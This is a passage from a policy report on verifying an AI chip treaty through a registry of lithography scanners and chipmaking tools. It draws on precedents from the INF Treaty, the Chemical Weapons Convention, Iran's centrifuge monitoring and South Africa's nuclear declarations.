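For scanners, the Rayleigh criterion (CD = k1 × λ / NA) offers a simple cut-off. In a single exposure, k1 can't go below 0.25. Using that value for every machine gives:

- EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 10 nm
- Immersion DUV: 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm
- Dry DUV: 0.25 × 193 / 0.93 ≈ 52 nm

A limit of 45 nm would cover all EUV and immersion scanners and exclude dry ones, such as SMEE's machine for 90-nanometre chips. Wavelength and NA are part of a scanner's design, so inspectors wouldn't have to rely on the maker's claims about speed or accuracy. Multiple exposures could also let a dry scanner print features smaller than 45 nm, so the limit might need to change if a fab managed to make advanced chips this way.

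Canon needs a separate rule because it sells no EUV or immersion scanners but does sell a nanoimprint machine, which presses a patterned mould into the resist. The formula doesn't apply to a mould, so the registry would use the finest feature the machine can print, which Canon puts at about 14 nm.

Etching and deposition tools are harder to divide because fabs use so many of them and can use the same tool for old and new types of chips. The House bill singles out a few types, including very low-temperature etching tools and the tools that make vertical connections through stacked chips, which high-bandwidth memory needs. The registry could list these tools individually, and each fab could report totals for the rest.

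| Level of detail | Tools | Western and Japanese makers | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per machine | EUV and immersion scanners, fine nanoimprint machines | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Aishengna, Yuliangsheng, SMEE |
| One entry per machine | Selected etching and deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC, SiCarrier |
| Totals for each fab | Other etching, deposition and measuring tools | The same three, and KLA | The same three, and smaller firms |

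The totals should count process chambers as well as tools. An etching or deposition tool often has several chambers around a shared wafer handler, so a fab could add capacity by adding chambers without changing its declared number of tools.

### What would each entry record?

The chip register in Scher and colleagues' draft is the closest model. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, wait for approval and let inspectors watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

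These rules suit scanners well, except for the draft's ban on salvaging parts from discarded chips without permission. Fabs keep old scanners running with parts from other machines, so a tool registry should allow this and give the main modules their own serial numbers. A stripped scanner would stay in the registry until inspectors had accounted for its projection lens, one of the hardest parts to replace.

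Here are two invented entries for scanners in the same fab:

| Field | ASML scanner | Aishengna scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Registry number | NL-00412 | CN-00007 |
| Model | TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di | First immersion model |
| Maker's serial number | 51873 | 0007 |
| Type and calculated resolution | Immersion DUV, 36 nm | Immersion DUV, 36 nm |
| Lens | Zeiss, serial 20418 | Imported, serial 0311 |
| Laser | Cymer, serial 7730 | Chinese-made, serial 0058 |
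| Owner | SMIC | SMIC |
| Location | Shanghai, fab A, bay 12 | Shanghai, fab A, bay 15 |
| Status | In production | In customer testing |
| Last change | Laser replaced, 3 March 2028 | Delivered, 14 January 2028 |
| Evidence for first entry | ASML's delivery file, then a visit | Factory gate record, then a visit |

The last row is where the two machines differ most, because only the ASML scanner has a supplier's file from outside China.

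The maker would open an entry when it finished assembling a machine, before any sale. The machine's owner would confirm delivery and then report moves, replaced modules and plans to scrap it. Each government would submit its companies' reports every 90 days. If ASML reported a delivery that no fab confirmed, an inspection visit would follow automatically.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that under older treaties, governments have tended not to demand challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. They propose letting unusual computing activity automatically trigger inspections of AI sites, so that no government has to make an accusation. A mismatch between two registry reports could likewise trigger inspections of scanners.

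### Who would do the checking?

Two governments can inspect each other directly, but this becomes unwieldy as more join. If the United States, China, the Netherlands and Japan each inspected the other three, they would need 12 inspection arrangements. Adding Taiwan, South Korea and Germany would bring the number to 42.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found the same pattern in a database of 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time. Institutions were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals.

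An international team could do the routine work, with one American and one Chinese observer on every visit. The observers would make it harder for either government to dismiss the findings, though they would also revive the worry about spying. Inspectors would see the whole registry, but toolmakers would see only the entries for their own machines, since a full list would show ASML's customers how many scanners their competitors had.

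Staffing an inspectorate could be difficult. Inspectors at the IAEA and at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, and the OPCW loses expertise because it limits employment to seven years. Many of the people who could recognise an altered scanner work for ASML or its competitors, and some would return to those companies after working as inspectors. A treaty could ban inspectors from joining a toolmaker for a few years after they leave, but the inspectorate would have to pay them enough to accept that.

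### Can a sanctioned company be a treaty partner?

The United States already restricts most of the Chinese companies that the registry would cover. Exporters need a licence to sell American technology to companies on the US Entity List. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies", the 1260H list.

| Company | US export restrictions | On the Pentagon's June 2026 list? |
|---|---|---|
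| SMEE | On the Entity List since 2022 | No |
| AMIES, an SMEE spin-off | Outside the Entity List when Kharon reported on it in 2026 | No |
| Naura | On the Entity List since December 2024 | No |
| AMEC | Lost its status as a pre-approved buyer in December 2024 | No |
| SiCarrier | Reportedly on the Entity List since December 2024 | No |

The largest round of listings came in December 2024, when the Commerce Department added 140 companies, according to TechNode's *US adds 140 Chinese semiconductor firms to Entity List* (2024). Rhodium Group's record lists Naura's parent company and several of its subsidiaries separately. On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the list, removed three companies from its programme for pre-approved buyers. AMEC had belonged to that programme until then, which Congressional Research Service's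 *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says made it easier for the company to buy American goods with both civilian and military uses.

The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) names SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and YMTC, but not Aishengna or any of the toolmakers in the table. Being on this list would harm the toolmakers less than being on the Entity List. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it must also stop buying goods and services that include theirs, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Mondaq's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026) distinguishes this list from the Treasury's much harsher one, which freezes a company's assets.

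Neither the Entity List nor the Pentagon's list would legally prevent a Chinese toolmaker from reporting serial numbers or admitting inspectors. The lists restrict what Americans can sell to it or buy from it, whereas the treaty's obligations would fall on the Chinese government. Inspections have also coexisted with export controls before. American inspectors moved in beside a Soviet missile factory in 1988, while Western countries were still using a joint committee, CoCom, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union.

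The practical problems are more serious. Inspectors who wanted to leave American-made cameras at Naura would presumably need an export licence, so the treaty should include a standing exemption for monitoring equipment. Complying with the treaty could also give the Pentagon more evidence for putting Chinese toolmakers on its list. It says it listed CXMT because the company is affiliated with China's industry ministry and the agency that oversees state-owned companies, and the industry ministry seems likely to collect the toolmakers' declarations.

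Sanctions also encourage companies to reorganise, which would complicate a registry. SMEE spun off AMIES in February 2025. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, AMIES has since acquired full or shared rights to several thousand SMEE patents, along with two SMEE subsidiaries that the United States hadn't listed. AMIES and SMEE share some owners and board members. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, quoted by Kharon, thinks the spin-off could have legitimate business reasons but has made it easier to buy American parts.

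The US rule on companies at least half owned by listed ones is suspended until at least 10 January 2027, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Even in force, it might not cover AMIES, whose direct links to SMEE are through shared minority owners. A registry could avoid this problem by attaching duties to factories and machine designs. If SMEE transferred its immersion scanner design to a new company, that company would have to report each machine. The House bill similarly covers the facilities of a toolmaker's subsidiaries, affiliates and successors.

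China also restricts exports to American companies. In June 2026 it barred its exporters from supplying ten of them with goods that have military uses, in response to the Pentagon's new list (Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026)). None of the ten is a major chip toolmaker, but Beijing could add Applied Materials or Lam. Both governments would therefore benefit from a rule against using registry data to choose sanctions targets. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because an official could claim to have learned about a factory some other way.

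### Watching the gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It also let each side monitor one of the other's missile plants for 13 years.

The Americans chose the missile plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 km east of Moscow. It had made the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. One stage of the SS-25 looked much like a stage of the SS-20, so inspectors had to check that no SS-20s were leaving the plant as SS-25s. Soviet inspectors went to the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile.

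Inspectors stayed outside the factory buildings. They could stop and weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, and X-ray some of the cargo. At Votkinsk, they could also have up to eight missile canisters opened each year. Elsewhere, each side could make 185 short-notice visits to declared missile sites over 13 years: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

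The worst dispute at the gates concerned the American X-ray machine. In March 1990, Soviet officials moved three missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans scan them, because the two sides had not yet settled how to operate the machine. The United States called this a violation. The governments then agreed on procedures, scanning went ahead and the treaty survived. A chip treaty should settle such details before the first shipment, including who may operate an instrument and what happens to a shipment when the instrument breaks down.

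The 1987 INF Treaty gave both sides equal inspection rights, but the effects were unequal. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. American inspectors monitored a working missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors monitored an American plant that had stopped making motors for the banned missile. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under a later treaty, START, until December 2009. Russia refused to let them continue under START's successor, arguing that the arrangement had become one-sided because Russian inspectors no longer monitored an American plant. Equal rules had helped make the monitoring acceptable in 1987, but Russia no longer wanted it once it got little in return.

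Gate monitoring would work less well for scanners than for missiles. An SS-25 left Votkinsk as one long object in a canister, whereas ASML ships a scanner in many crates. Inspectors would need to count a part that every scanner needs, most obviously the projection lens. ASML's lenses come from Zeiss in Germany, so inspectors might have to watch Zeiss's gate as well.

The inspectors' workloads would also be uneven. At ASML's 2024 shipment rate, a team there would check more than two immersion scanners a week. A team in Shanghai would check about one a month, even if China met its highest reported target for 2026.

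### Inspecting private companies in the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to private industry in 193 countries. Governments declare plants that make or use certain chemicals, and the OPCW sends inspectors to a selection of them. In a typical year before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections. Roughly 5,000 sites were eligible, so each was inspected about once in 20 years on average. Advanced fabs and toolmakers are few enough for inspectors to visit every one each year.

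For routine visits to most ordinary chemical plants, inspectors give five days' notice and stay no more than 24 hours. They tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with its declaration, and look for signs that it is making banned chemicals. Sites that handle more dangerous chemicals get only two days' notice, and inspectors can stay for four days and take samples.

Companies protect their trade secrets through a procedure called managed access. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers before the inspectors enter. It can limit chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present, so the result doesn't reveal what else is in the sample. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of inspecting them all. If the host denies access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show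 by other means that it is complying.

Most managed-access measures could work in a fab. Staff could switch off the screens that display process settings and cover the wafers, while leaving the scanners' serial plates visible. Inspectors could pick bays at random and use a simple instrument to check that a scanner has a 193-nanometre laser and an immersion lens. Managed access would protect less at ASML or Aishengna, where the layout of a half-built machine may be a secret. Inspectors there could count finished machines in a separate hall near the exit.

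The convention's main disputes have been about whether all members were following the same rules. The United States had helped write them, but Congress didn't pass the necessary law until October 1998, and inspections of American industry began only in May 2000. Other members complained that their companies had been admitting inspectors for years while American ones had not. The American law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and it prohibits inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. If Congress added similar exceptions to a chip treaty, China would probably demand them too, and either government could then block the inspection of a factory that worried the other.

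A formula can also affect countries differently without naming them. For most ordinary chemical plants, the convention limits a country's inspections each year to 3 plus 5 percent of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 sites can receive up to eight inspections, equal to 8 percent of its sites, while a country with 1,000 can receive up to 20, or 2 percent. Any one plant is therefore less likely to be inspected in the countries with the largest chemical industries, including China and the United States. Negotiators should test any limit on fab visits against the number of fabs in each country.

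No government has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the convention. Routine visits have become normal business for chemical companies, but managed access has never been tested in the hardest case, where a hostile government tries to enter a site that the host wants to keep closed.

### Who would learn more?

American officials would learn more than Chinese officials from counting machines at the factory gates. ASML reports how many machines it sells, so Chinese inspectors there would mostly confirm published figures, while outsiders can only guess at Aishengna's output. China would learn more from the registry's list of installed machines, which would show where American and Taiwanese fabs keep their EUV scanners.

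China, however, would have more to gain in technology. A Chinese engineer who saw ASML assembling an EUV scanner might learn something useful, while ASML probably has little to learn from Aishengna. Keeping inspectors at the factory gates would still produce the count while limiting both sides' access to secrets, so the allies should prefer it even though they would give up some access to Chinese factories.

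Each country also has sites it would want to exclude. China's EUV prototype is in a high-security laboratory, and the United States has fabs that make chips for its armed forces. If the registry included prototypes, China would have to declare the laboratory, and ASML would have to declare its next scanners years before it sold them. Excluding prototypes would let a government avoid declaring a working machine by calling it experimental. A reasonable compromise would be to require registration once a prototype has printed its first full wafer.

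Scher and colleagues would allow lighter checks at sensitive data centres, but they warn that an agreement could lose support if countries see the differences as unfair. Each country could exempt the same small number of toolmakers' buildings from visits, if inspectors could monitor the exits for scanners being moved out. This might still favour a country with a small industry, which could hide a larger share of it in those buildings.

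### What the Netherlands and Japan would have to accept

The Netherlands and Japan would bear much of the burden. They host ASML, Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron, so they would have to admit Chinese inspectors to companies they have spent years protecting from Chinese industrial espionage. They would also have to share confidential records of sales to customers such as TSMC and Samsung.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Netherlands and Japan would also lose control over exports, because the American and Chinese vetoes on tool sales would apply to their companies. China could stop ASML from selling a scanner to TSMC, and the United States could stop Tokyo Electron from selling an etching tool to Samsung. The Dutch government already objects to Washington's say over its exports and would be unlikely to welcome a second government with the same power.

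A registry doesn't need such a veto. Toolmakers could notify the inspectorate of each sale and deliver the machine once it was in the registry. This would give up some of the draft's protection against a country that buys tools and then leaves the treaty, but the Netherlands and Japan would be more likely to join. Both countries should also have an equal vote on the registry's rules, since Baker found that negotiators of nuclear inspections faced pressure to protect commercial secrets and national competitiveness. The governments with the most successful toolmakers would feel that pressure most.

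### What China has said about intrusive inspection

China doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it would let foreign inspectors into its toolmakers. It says in general that it accepts verification but opposes its abuse. When it signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, it declared that no country should use espionage or human intelligence to violate its sovereignty in the name of verification. During the negotiations, it had also pushed to make on-site inspections harder to start. China would probably raise the same objection to a chip treaty that let American tips trigger visits to its factories, which is another reason to have mismatched records trigger the visits instead.

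Beijing has also rejected equal treatment when the two sides' holdings were unequal. In 2020 it refused to join American and Russian nuclear arms talks, and a senior diplomat said China would be happy to take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. Chinese negotiators could similarly argue that a freeze on the number of lithography scanners would preserve the allies' lead. A registry that only counted scanners would be easier to defend, because China could keep building them.

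China's conduct has been more accommodating than some of its statements. It has admitted OPCW inspectors several hundred times. It has been less open to American officials who want to check how Chinese companies use licensed technology, and who have had difficulty making these visits, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October 2022 the United States threatened tighter restrictions on companies whose governments prevented the checks. China then allowed more checks, and that December the United States removed about 25 Chinese companies from a list of buyers it had been unable to verify.

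Those visits were brief, and China received no right to make similar ones in the United States, so they are weak evidence that Beijing would accept permanent monitors outside Aishengna's factory. But they suggest that it will admit foreign officials to Chinese companies when those companies have something specific to gain, such as the removal of SMEE or Naura from the Entity List.

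## How can inspectors track tools that a country builds for itself?

Inspectors can track domestically built scanners by keeping a running count of the machines and counting the parts every scanner needs. They can't rely on the maker's figures for either count, because the maker, its customers and their government may all want to hide the same machine.

When ASML sells a scanner to SMIC, some of the records stay in the Netherlands, where the Chinese government can't alter them. The Chinese state owns Aishengna, the maker of China's first immersion scanners, and Aishengna's first customers answer to the same government. If a company in Huawei's network built a scanner for a Huawei fab, there might be no sale to record.

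| How a Chinese fab gets a scanner | Records abroad | Records in China |
|---|---|---|
| Buys it from ASML | ASML's sales and service files, Dutch export licence | Customs entry, the fab's purchase and installation files |
| Buys it from Aishengna | Foreign suppliers' files on any imported parts | Sales contract, delivery note, the fab's files |
| Builds it or gets it from an affiliate | Foreign suppliers' files on any imported parts | Internal work orders and payroll |

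If makers had to register every finished scanner before selling it, a maker could avoid registering its scanners by sending them to a fab as parts, slightly unfinished, and completing them there. The treaty could prevent this by treating a scanner as finished once its projection lens is in the frame.

### The tool balance

The running count adapts the sum that nuclear inspectors use for uranium and plutonium:

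Expected stock = opening stock + tools made + tools imported − tools exported − tools scrapped

Suppose a country starts the year with 200 scanners, makes 30 and scraps 10, with no imports or exports. It should end the year with 220. If inspectors find 214, six are unexplained.

The national total can hide larger errors that cancel out, so inspectors should also calculate a balance for each site:

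| Site | Expected | Found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab A | 120 | 117 | −3 |
| Fab B | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Toolmaker's factory | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Warehouse | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Total | 220 | 214 | −6 |

Eight scanners are missing from their expected locations, and the factory has two extra. Serial numbers show that the two extra machines came from fab A for repair, which leaves one scanner missing from fab A and five from the warehouse. The owner may have stripped these six for parts without reporting it, or moved them to a secret fab. Inspectors can't tell which from the balance, but they know which machines to ask about.

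The sum would still balance if the factory hid some of its output, so inspectors need their own estimate of how many scanners it made.

Inspectors could check how many scanners a factory reports making by placing monitors at its gate. They could also estimate how many it can make. If each scanner occupies an assembly and testing bay for four months, a factory with 12 bays could finish 36 a year. If it reported only 30, it would have to explain the shortfall. The explanation might be innocent, since new machines often need extra testing.

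### Counting lenses, lasers and wafer stages

Inspectors can check the production figure further by counting components. A DUV scanner has tens of thousands of parts in about a dozen major groups, according to TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. The most useful parts to count are ones that every scanner needs and few factories can make:

- **Light source:** a laser that produces the 193-nanometre light.
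- **Projection optics:** a set of lenses that shrinks the pattern on the mask and focuses it on the wafer.
- **Wafer stage:** a moving table that holds the wafer under the lens. In ASML's EUV machines, it positions the wafer to within a nanometre and adjusts it 20,000 times a second, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*

The lens set is probably the best of the three to count because it can stay in a scanner for many years. Lasers wear out, so fabs regularly buy replacements and parts for them.

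Suppose the country obtained 40 lens sets in the year it reported making 30 scanners. The extra ten could be in ten hidden machines, but the factory says six replaced damaged lenses and four are in stock. Inspectors can ask to see the four spares and the six damaged sets. If the factory can show them only three damaged sets, three sets remain unexplained.

Other components can narrow the range. If the country also obtained 45 lasers but only 34 wafer stages, it can't have built more than 34 complete scanners, so at most four are hidden. This assumes that it had no stages left over from earlier years, so the first inventory should include components as well as complete scanners.

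To hide four scanners, the government would have to conceal four lens sets, four lasers and four stages, or invent uses for them. It could order all three manufacturers to falsify their books, but more people would then know, and inspectors would have more chances to find a mistake.

### Who makes China's scanner components?

| Component | Foreign makers | Chinese makers | Position in late 2026 |
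|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Cymer, Gigaphoton | RSLaser | In older SMEE scanners; accounts of its immersion laser conflict |
| Projection optics | Zeiss | Fujian Zhiqi Photonics | No reported replacement yet for the Zeiss lens |
| Wafer stage | VDL, for ASML's EUV machines | Beijing U-Precision | Little public information |
| Other optical parts | Several European companies | Focuslight, UP Optotech, Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics | Reported suppliers to SMEE |

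RSLaser is the leading Chinese developer of DUV light sources, but it is unclear whether its lasers are good enough for immersion scanners. James describes a prototype for 90- and 65-nanometre tools that is generations behind what a 28-nanometre scanner needs. TrendForce cites a post on the Chinese finance site East Money that says RSLaser's laser is already in SMEE's 28-nanometre immersion scanner. Inspectors could find out whether it is by examining the scanner.

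The projection lens is more of a problem for China. Two people told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng, the start-up behind an earlier immersion prototype, uses Zeiss lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry insiders suggested to the newspaper that the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market.

If a second-hand lens still has its serial number, Zeiss or ASML may be able to tell inspectors which scanner it came from. A Zeiss lens in a Yuliangsheng machine might then explain one of the scanners missing from the warehouse. The number of second-hand lenses also can't exceed the number of dismantled ASML scanners plus any spares that ASML has lost track of.

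Records of imported parts could also help inspectors estimate recent production. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components still come from Japan and that supply delays have limited China to about five immersion scanners in 2026. If that is right, Japanese exporters' records could help inspectors judge whether the reported target of 12 was realistic. The plan to build 20 in 2027 depends on a domestic parts industry that doesn't exist yet, so these records may become less useful as production grows.

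Chinese-made components may contain foreign parts. The China Project's *China's semiconductor industry can't quit German optics* (2023) reports that SMEE tends to buy optical systems from Chinese companies, but that China's optics companies still use foreign suppliers. It compares this to Japan in the 1980s, which described its satellites as entirely domestic because it counted only the first tier of suppliers. SMEE's claim to source 90 percent of its key components in China could also overlook suppliers further down the chain. Inspectors would need to find out what the lens maker imports as well as what SMEE imports.

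Chinese component makers can't provide independent evidence if the scanner's user partly owns them. Huawei's venture arm took a 4.76 percent stake in the laser maker RSLaser in 2021 (Caixin Global, 2021). TNW reports that a Huawei-backed fund bought 37 percent of the lens maker Fujian Zhiqi in 2023 for about $15 million. Huawei also has its own fabs, so inspectors who compared the books of all three might only be comparing records from within Huawei's network, and they would need to watch the workshops too.

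### How inspectors monitored Iran's centrifuge parts

The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran agreed to let inspectors monitor its centrifuge parts in return for sanctions relief. Iran made its own centrifuges, so inspectors couldn't count them from a foreign supplier's sales. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a tube called a rotor, whose sections are connected by flexible joints called bellows. USIP's *Iran's Centrifuges* explains that rotors and bellows both need a strong, light material such as carbon fibre or special steel.

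The Iran nuclear deal, which the UN Security Council (2015) endorsed, provided for 20 years of monitoring. Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those inside existing centrifuges, and report every change. Inspectors could count the parts and number each one.

Iran also had to declare where it made the parts and which equipment it used. This included flow-forming machines, which stretch metal into thin tubes, and filament-winding machines, which wind carbon fibre. Iran even had to declare the mandrels, the rods around which the machines shape a tube. The IAEA used cameras and seals to check what Iran did with this equipment.

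The Iran nuclear deal tied the production of spare centrifuges to breakdowns. Iran had to replace failed IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest type, with machines from storage. It could make new ones only when that stock fell to 500, and no faster than the average rate of failure. The IAEA confirmed that a centrifuge had failed before Iran removed it. A chip treaty could similarly let a lens maker produce spares only as fast as inspectors confirmed that old lenses had failed.

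The monitoring let inspectors detect Iran's violations but not stop them. After Iran began abandoning the limits in 2019, the IAEA found that Iran had used the declared equipment to make parts for centrifuges the deal didn't allow.

### How the IAEA lost count

On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped declaring its rotors and bellows and stopped inspectors from checking the inventory. It let the cameras keep recording, but the footage stayed under seal in Iran. Crisis Group reports that Iran refused to hand over the memory cards until it resumed its commitments under the deal.

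In June 2021, an incident that Iran blamed on Israeli sabotage destroyed one of the four cameras at a workshop in Karaj and badly damaged another. Iran removed all four and didn't let the IAEA install replacements until December, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Moves Machines for Making Centrifuge Parts to Natanz* (2022). The agency couldn't be certain whether the workshop had made anything in the meantime. In June 2022, the IAEA acknowledged in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) that it could no longer recover a complete record of production since February 2021.

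Iran also moved the Karaj machines to a new workshop at Natanz, and inspectors kept track of them. The IAEA found the machines still under seal at Natanz in April 2022. Inspectors installed cameras and only then removed the seals, the day before production was due to start. A chip treaty could use the same sequence when a lens maker moves its equipment.

In June 2022, Iran made the IAEA remove all 27 cameras the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA said it might still be able to check Iran's figures if Iran allowed the cameras back within three to four weeks, but Iran didn't. By September, the IAEA had concluded that even with complete records, extra inspections and intact footage, it would face "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges Iran had.

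Iran could have made centrifuges during the gap in monitoring and stored them anywhere. Inspectors could compare its records with electricity bills and purchases of materials, but they couldn't go back and watch the workshops. A centrifuge that has never held uranium also has no radioactive traces to help inspectors find it. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) said that continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors and bellows "will not be possible to restore".

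Inspectors still visited Iran's enrichment plants until June 2025, when more than 20,000 centrifuges were installed there. They could count those machines but not any that Iran had made and left in storage. Iran could end the monitoring of centrifuge components without closing its plants to inspectors because its basic safeguards agreement covers nuclear material, which unused rotors don't contain.

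The missing count became more important after Israel and the United States bombed the plants that month. In its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025), the Institute for Science and International Security judged that the attacks had destroyed or disabled almost 22,000 installed centrifuges. But for the first time in over 15 years, the institute declined to estimate how quickly Iran could make weapon-grade uranium, because it would have had to guess how many centrifuges Iran had in storage and how much of its enriched uranium was still usable.

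Losing the count also makes a new agreement harder. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warned in 2022 that "no one can go into an agreement without knowing what your baseline is", according to Crisis Group. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still didn't know in November 2026 the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the bombing began.

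A chip treaty could avoid some of these problems. The basic agreement could include monitoring of toolmakers and their main suppliers, so that no country could end the monitoring separately. Cameras could also send encrypted footage abroad every day. A government could still switch them off, but it couldn't withhold footage they had already sent.

Short gaps in monitoring would matter less for scanners than for centrifuges because scanners take longer to build. A factory making 20 a year would finish one or two in four weeks. If it ran unwatched for as long as Iran's workshops did between February 2021 and June 2025, it could make nearly 90. Scanners are also much larger than centrifuges and need regular maintenance, so a hidden stock would be harder to keep in working order.

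Lens workshops would be harder to monitor than rotor workshops in one respect, because the same polishing equipment may lawfully make lenses for telescopes or medical devices. Inspectors would have to recognise a lithography lens before it was complete. They might track the blocks of high-purity glass used to make it, but a country might use glass they hadn't monitored. Iran made rotors from carbon fibre that inspectors had never monitored, so the IAEA couldn't confirm how many it was making.

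### Resist, masks and engineers

Another of the best signs of a working scanner is the track, a machine that coats the wafer with resist before exposure and develops the pattern afterwards. James says that fabs buy the track and scanner together because the two have to match, and that Tokyo Electron had 89 percent of the track market in 2022. If a fab buys 12 tracks for immersion lithography but declares only 10 scanners, inspectors should ask what the other two tracks are for. This check will become less reliable as Chinese tracks improve. Kingsemi, in Shenyang, already makes tracks for 28-nanometre production.

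Photoresist records would be unlikely to reveal a small secret fab. Foreign companies make nearly all immersion resist, but such a fab would use very little of it. If each coating takes two millilitres, a thousand advanced wafers with 100 exposures each would need 200 litres. China's 350 or so foreign immersion scanners would use about 840,000 litres a year if each ran at half its theoretical limit of 2.4 million exposures. The secret fab's share would be around 0.02 percent, which a lawful fab could easily hide as waste. Resist records would be more useful for checking whether a large declared fab was busier than it admitted.

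Inspectors could use masks to identify which chip a fab was making. James cites a comparison in which a 7-nanometre process without EUV needs about 19 masks for its multiple-patterning steps, while a similar process with EUV needs about ten. But one set of masks can print thousands of wafers, so a secret fab might need only a single order. Inspectors would have to see that order or the mask patterns, and chip designers guard those closely.

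Repairs to unreliable new scanners would leave a regular trail of parts shipments and engineers' travel, which inspectors could compare with the toolmaker's list of declared scanners. If engineers kept travelling to a city where the toolmaker had no declared customers, inspectors would have a reason to visit. A government could avoid this travel by stationing engineers permanently at a secret fab, but inspectors might notice their absence from other sites.

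### Upgraded and rebuilt scanners

An upgrade can increase a fab's output without changing the number of scanners. Chinese fabs have reportedly improved older ASML immersion machines with better wafer stages, optics and sensors, some taken from scanners dismantled abroad. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, do the work. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* points out that such an upgrade is hard to tell from an ordinary repair.

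Upgrading a scanner matters little if a treaty only counts scanners, because the machine is already on the list. If the treaty also limits production capacity, inspectors could measure the machine's speed and alignment each year by asking the fab to print a standard test pattern. The test wouldn't reveal the design of any commercial chip.

Scrapped scanners are a bigger problem. The country in the example scrapped ten. If inspectors removed those from the balance after seeing only the empty frames, the country could put the lenses into ten new scanners. It would then have 50 lens sets for the 30 scanners it reported making. Inspectors should keep a separate lens account and remove a lens from it only after they have seen it destroyed.

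The lens account could also help explain the five scanners missing from the warehouse. Suppose the owner says it stripped them for parts, and shows inspectors three of the lenses on a shelf and the other two in declared domestic scanners. If the serial numbers match, no complete machine is missing. If the owner can't produce any of the lenses, the country might have up to five hidden scanners.

Parts from old scanners can also go into a different type of machine. TrendForce relays a Reuters report that China built its EUV prototype partly with components from older ASML systems. EUV scanners use mirrors instead of lenses, so the lens account wouldn't show that someone was building one. Inspectors would also have to ask what happened to the other major parts of each dismantled scanner.

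## How can a first declaration of tools and fabs be shown to be complete?

The tool balance takes its opening figure from the country's first declaration. If that declaration leaves out ten scanners, the balance can add up every year afterwards without revealing them.

Inspectors can check that a declaration is correct by working through a finite list, for example by going to bay 12 of fab A and confirming that the scanner with the declared serial number is there. To check that the declaration is complete, they have to look for machines that aren't on the list, in places that may not be on it either, and finding one building empty doesn't help them rule out the next. They therefore rely on traces that a hidden item would leave elsewhere, such as a purchase record, an electricity bill or an engineer who remembers installing it. Nuclear inspectors tried this in South Africa, North Korea and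 Syria, with very different results.

### South Africa's production records

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and took them apart before its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September 1991. Six weeks later it declared its nuclear material and sites to the IAEA, without revealing that it had made bombs. The IAEA's members asked the agency to check whether the declaration was complete.

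The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team of senior inspectors checked whether the country's first declaration was complete. The government first offered the operating records of a closed pilot plant that had made highly enriched uranium. The team considered these insufficient and also obtained the plant's accounts, its electricity consumption since 1980 and figures for past imports and transfers. Safeguards agreements require governments to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors made random checks across all the records, then studied the periods when production had fluctuated.

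They used the records to reconstruct the plant's output. The uranium-235 that went into the plant should have come out in either the enriched product or the depleted leftovers. At first the amounts didn't balance. The plant's managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully but not the depleted uranium, which had little financial value.

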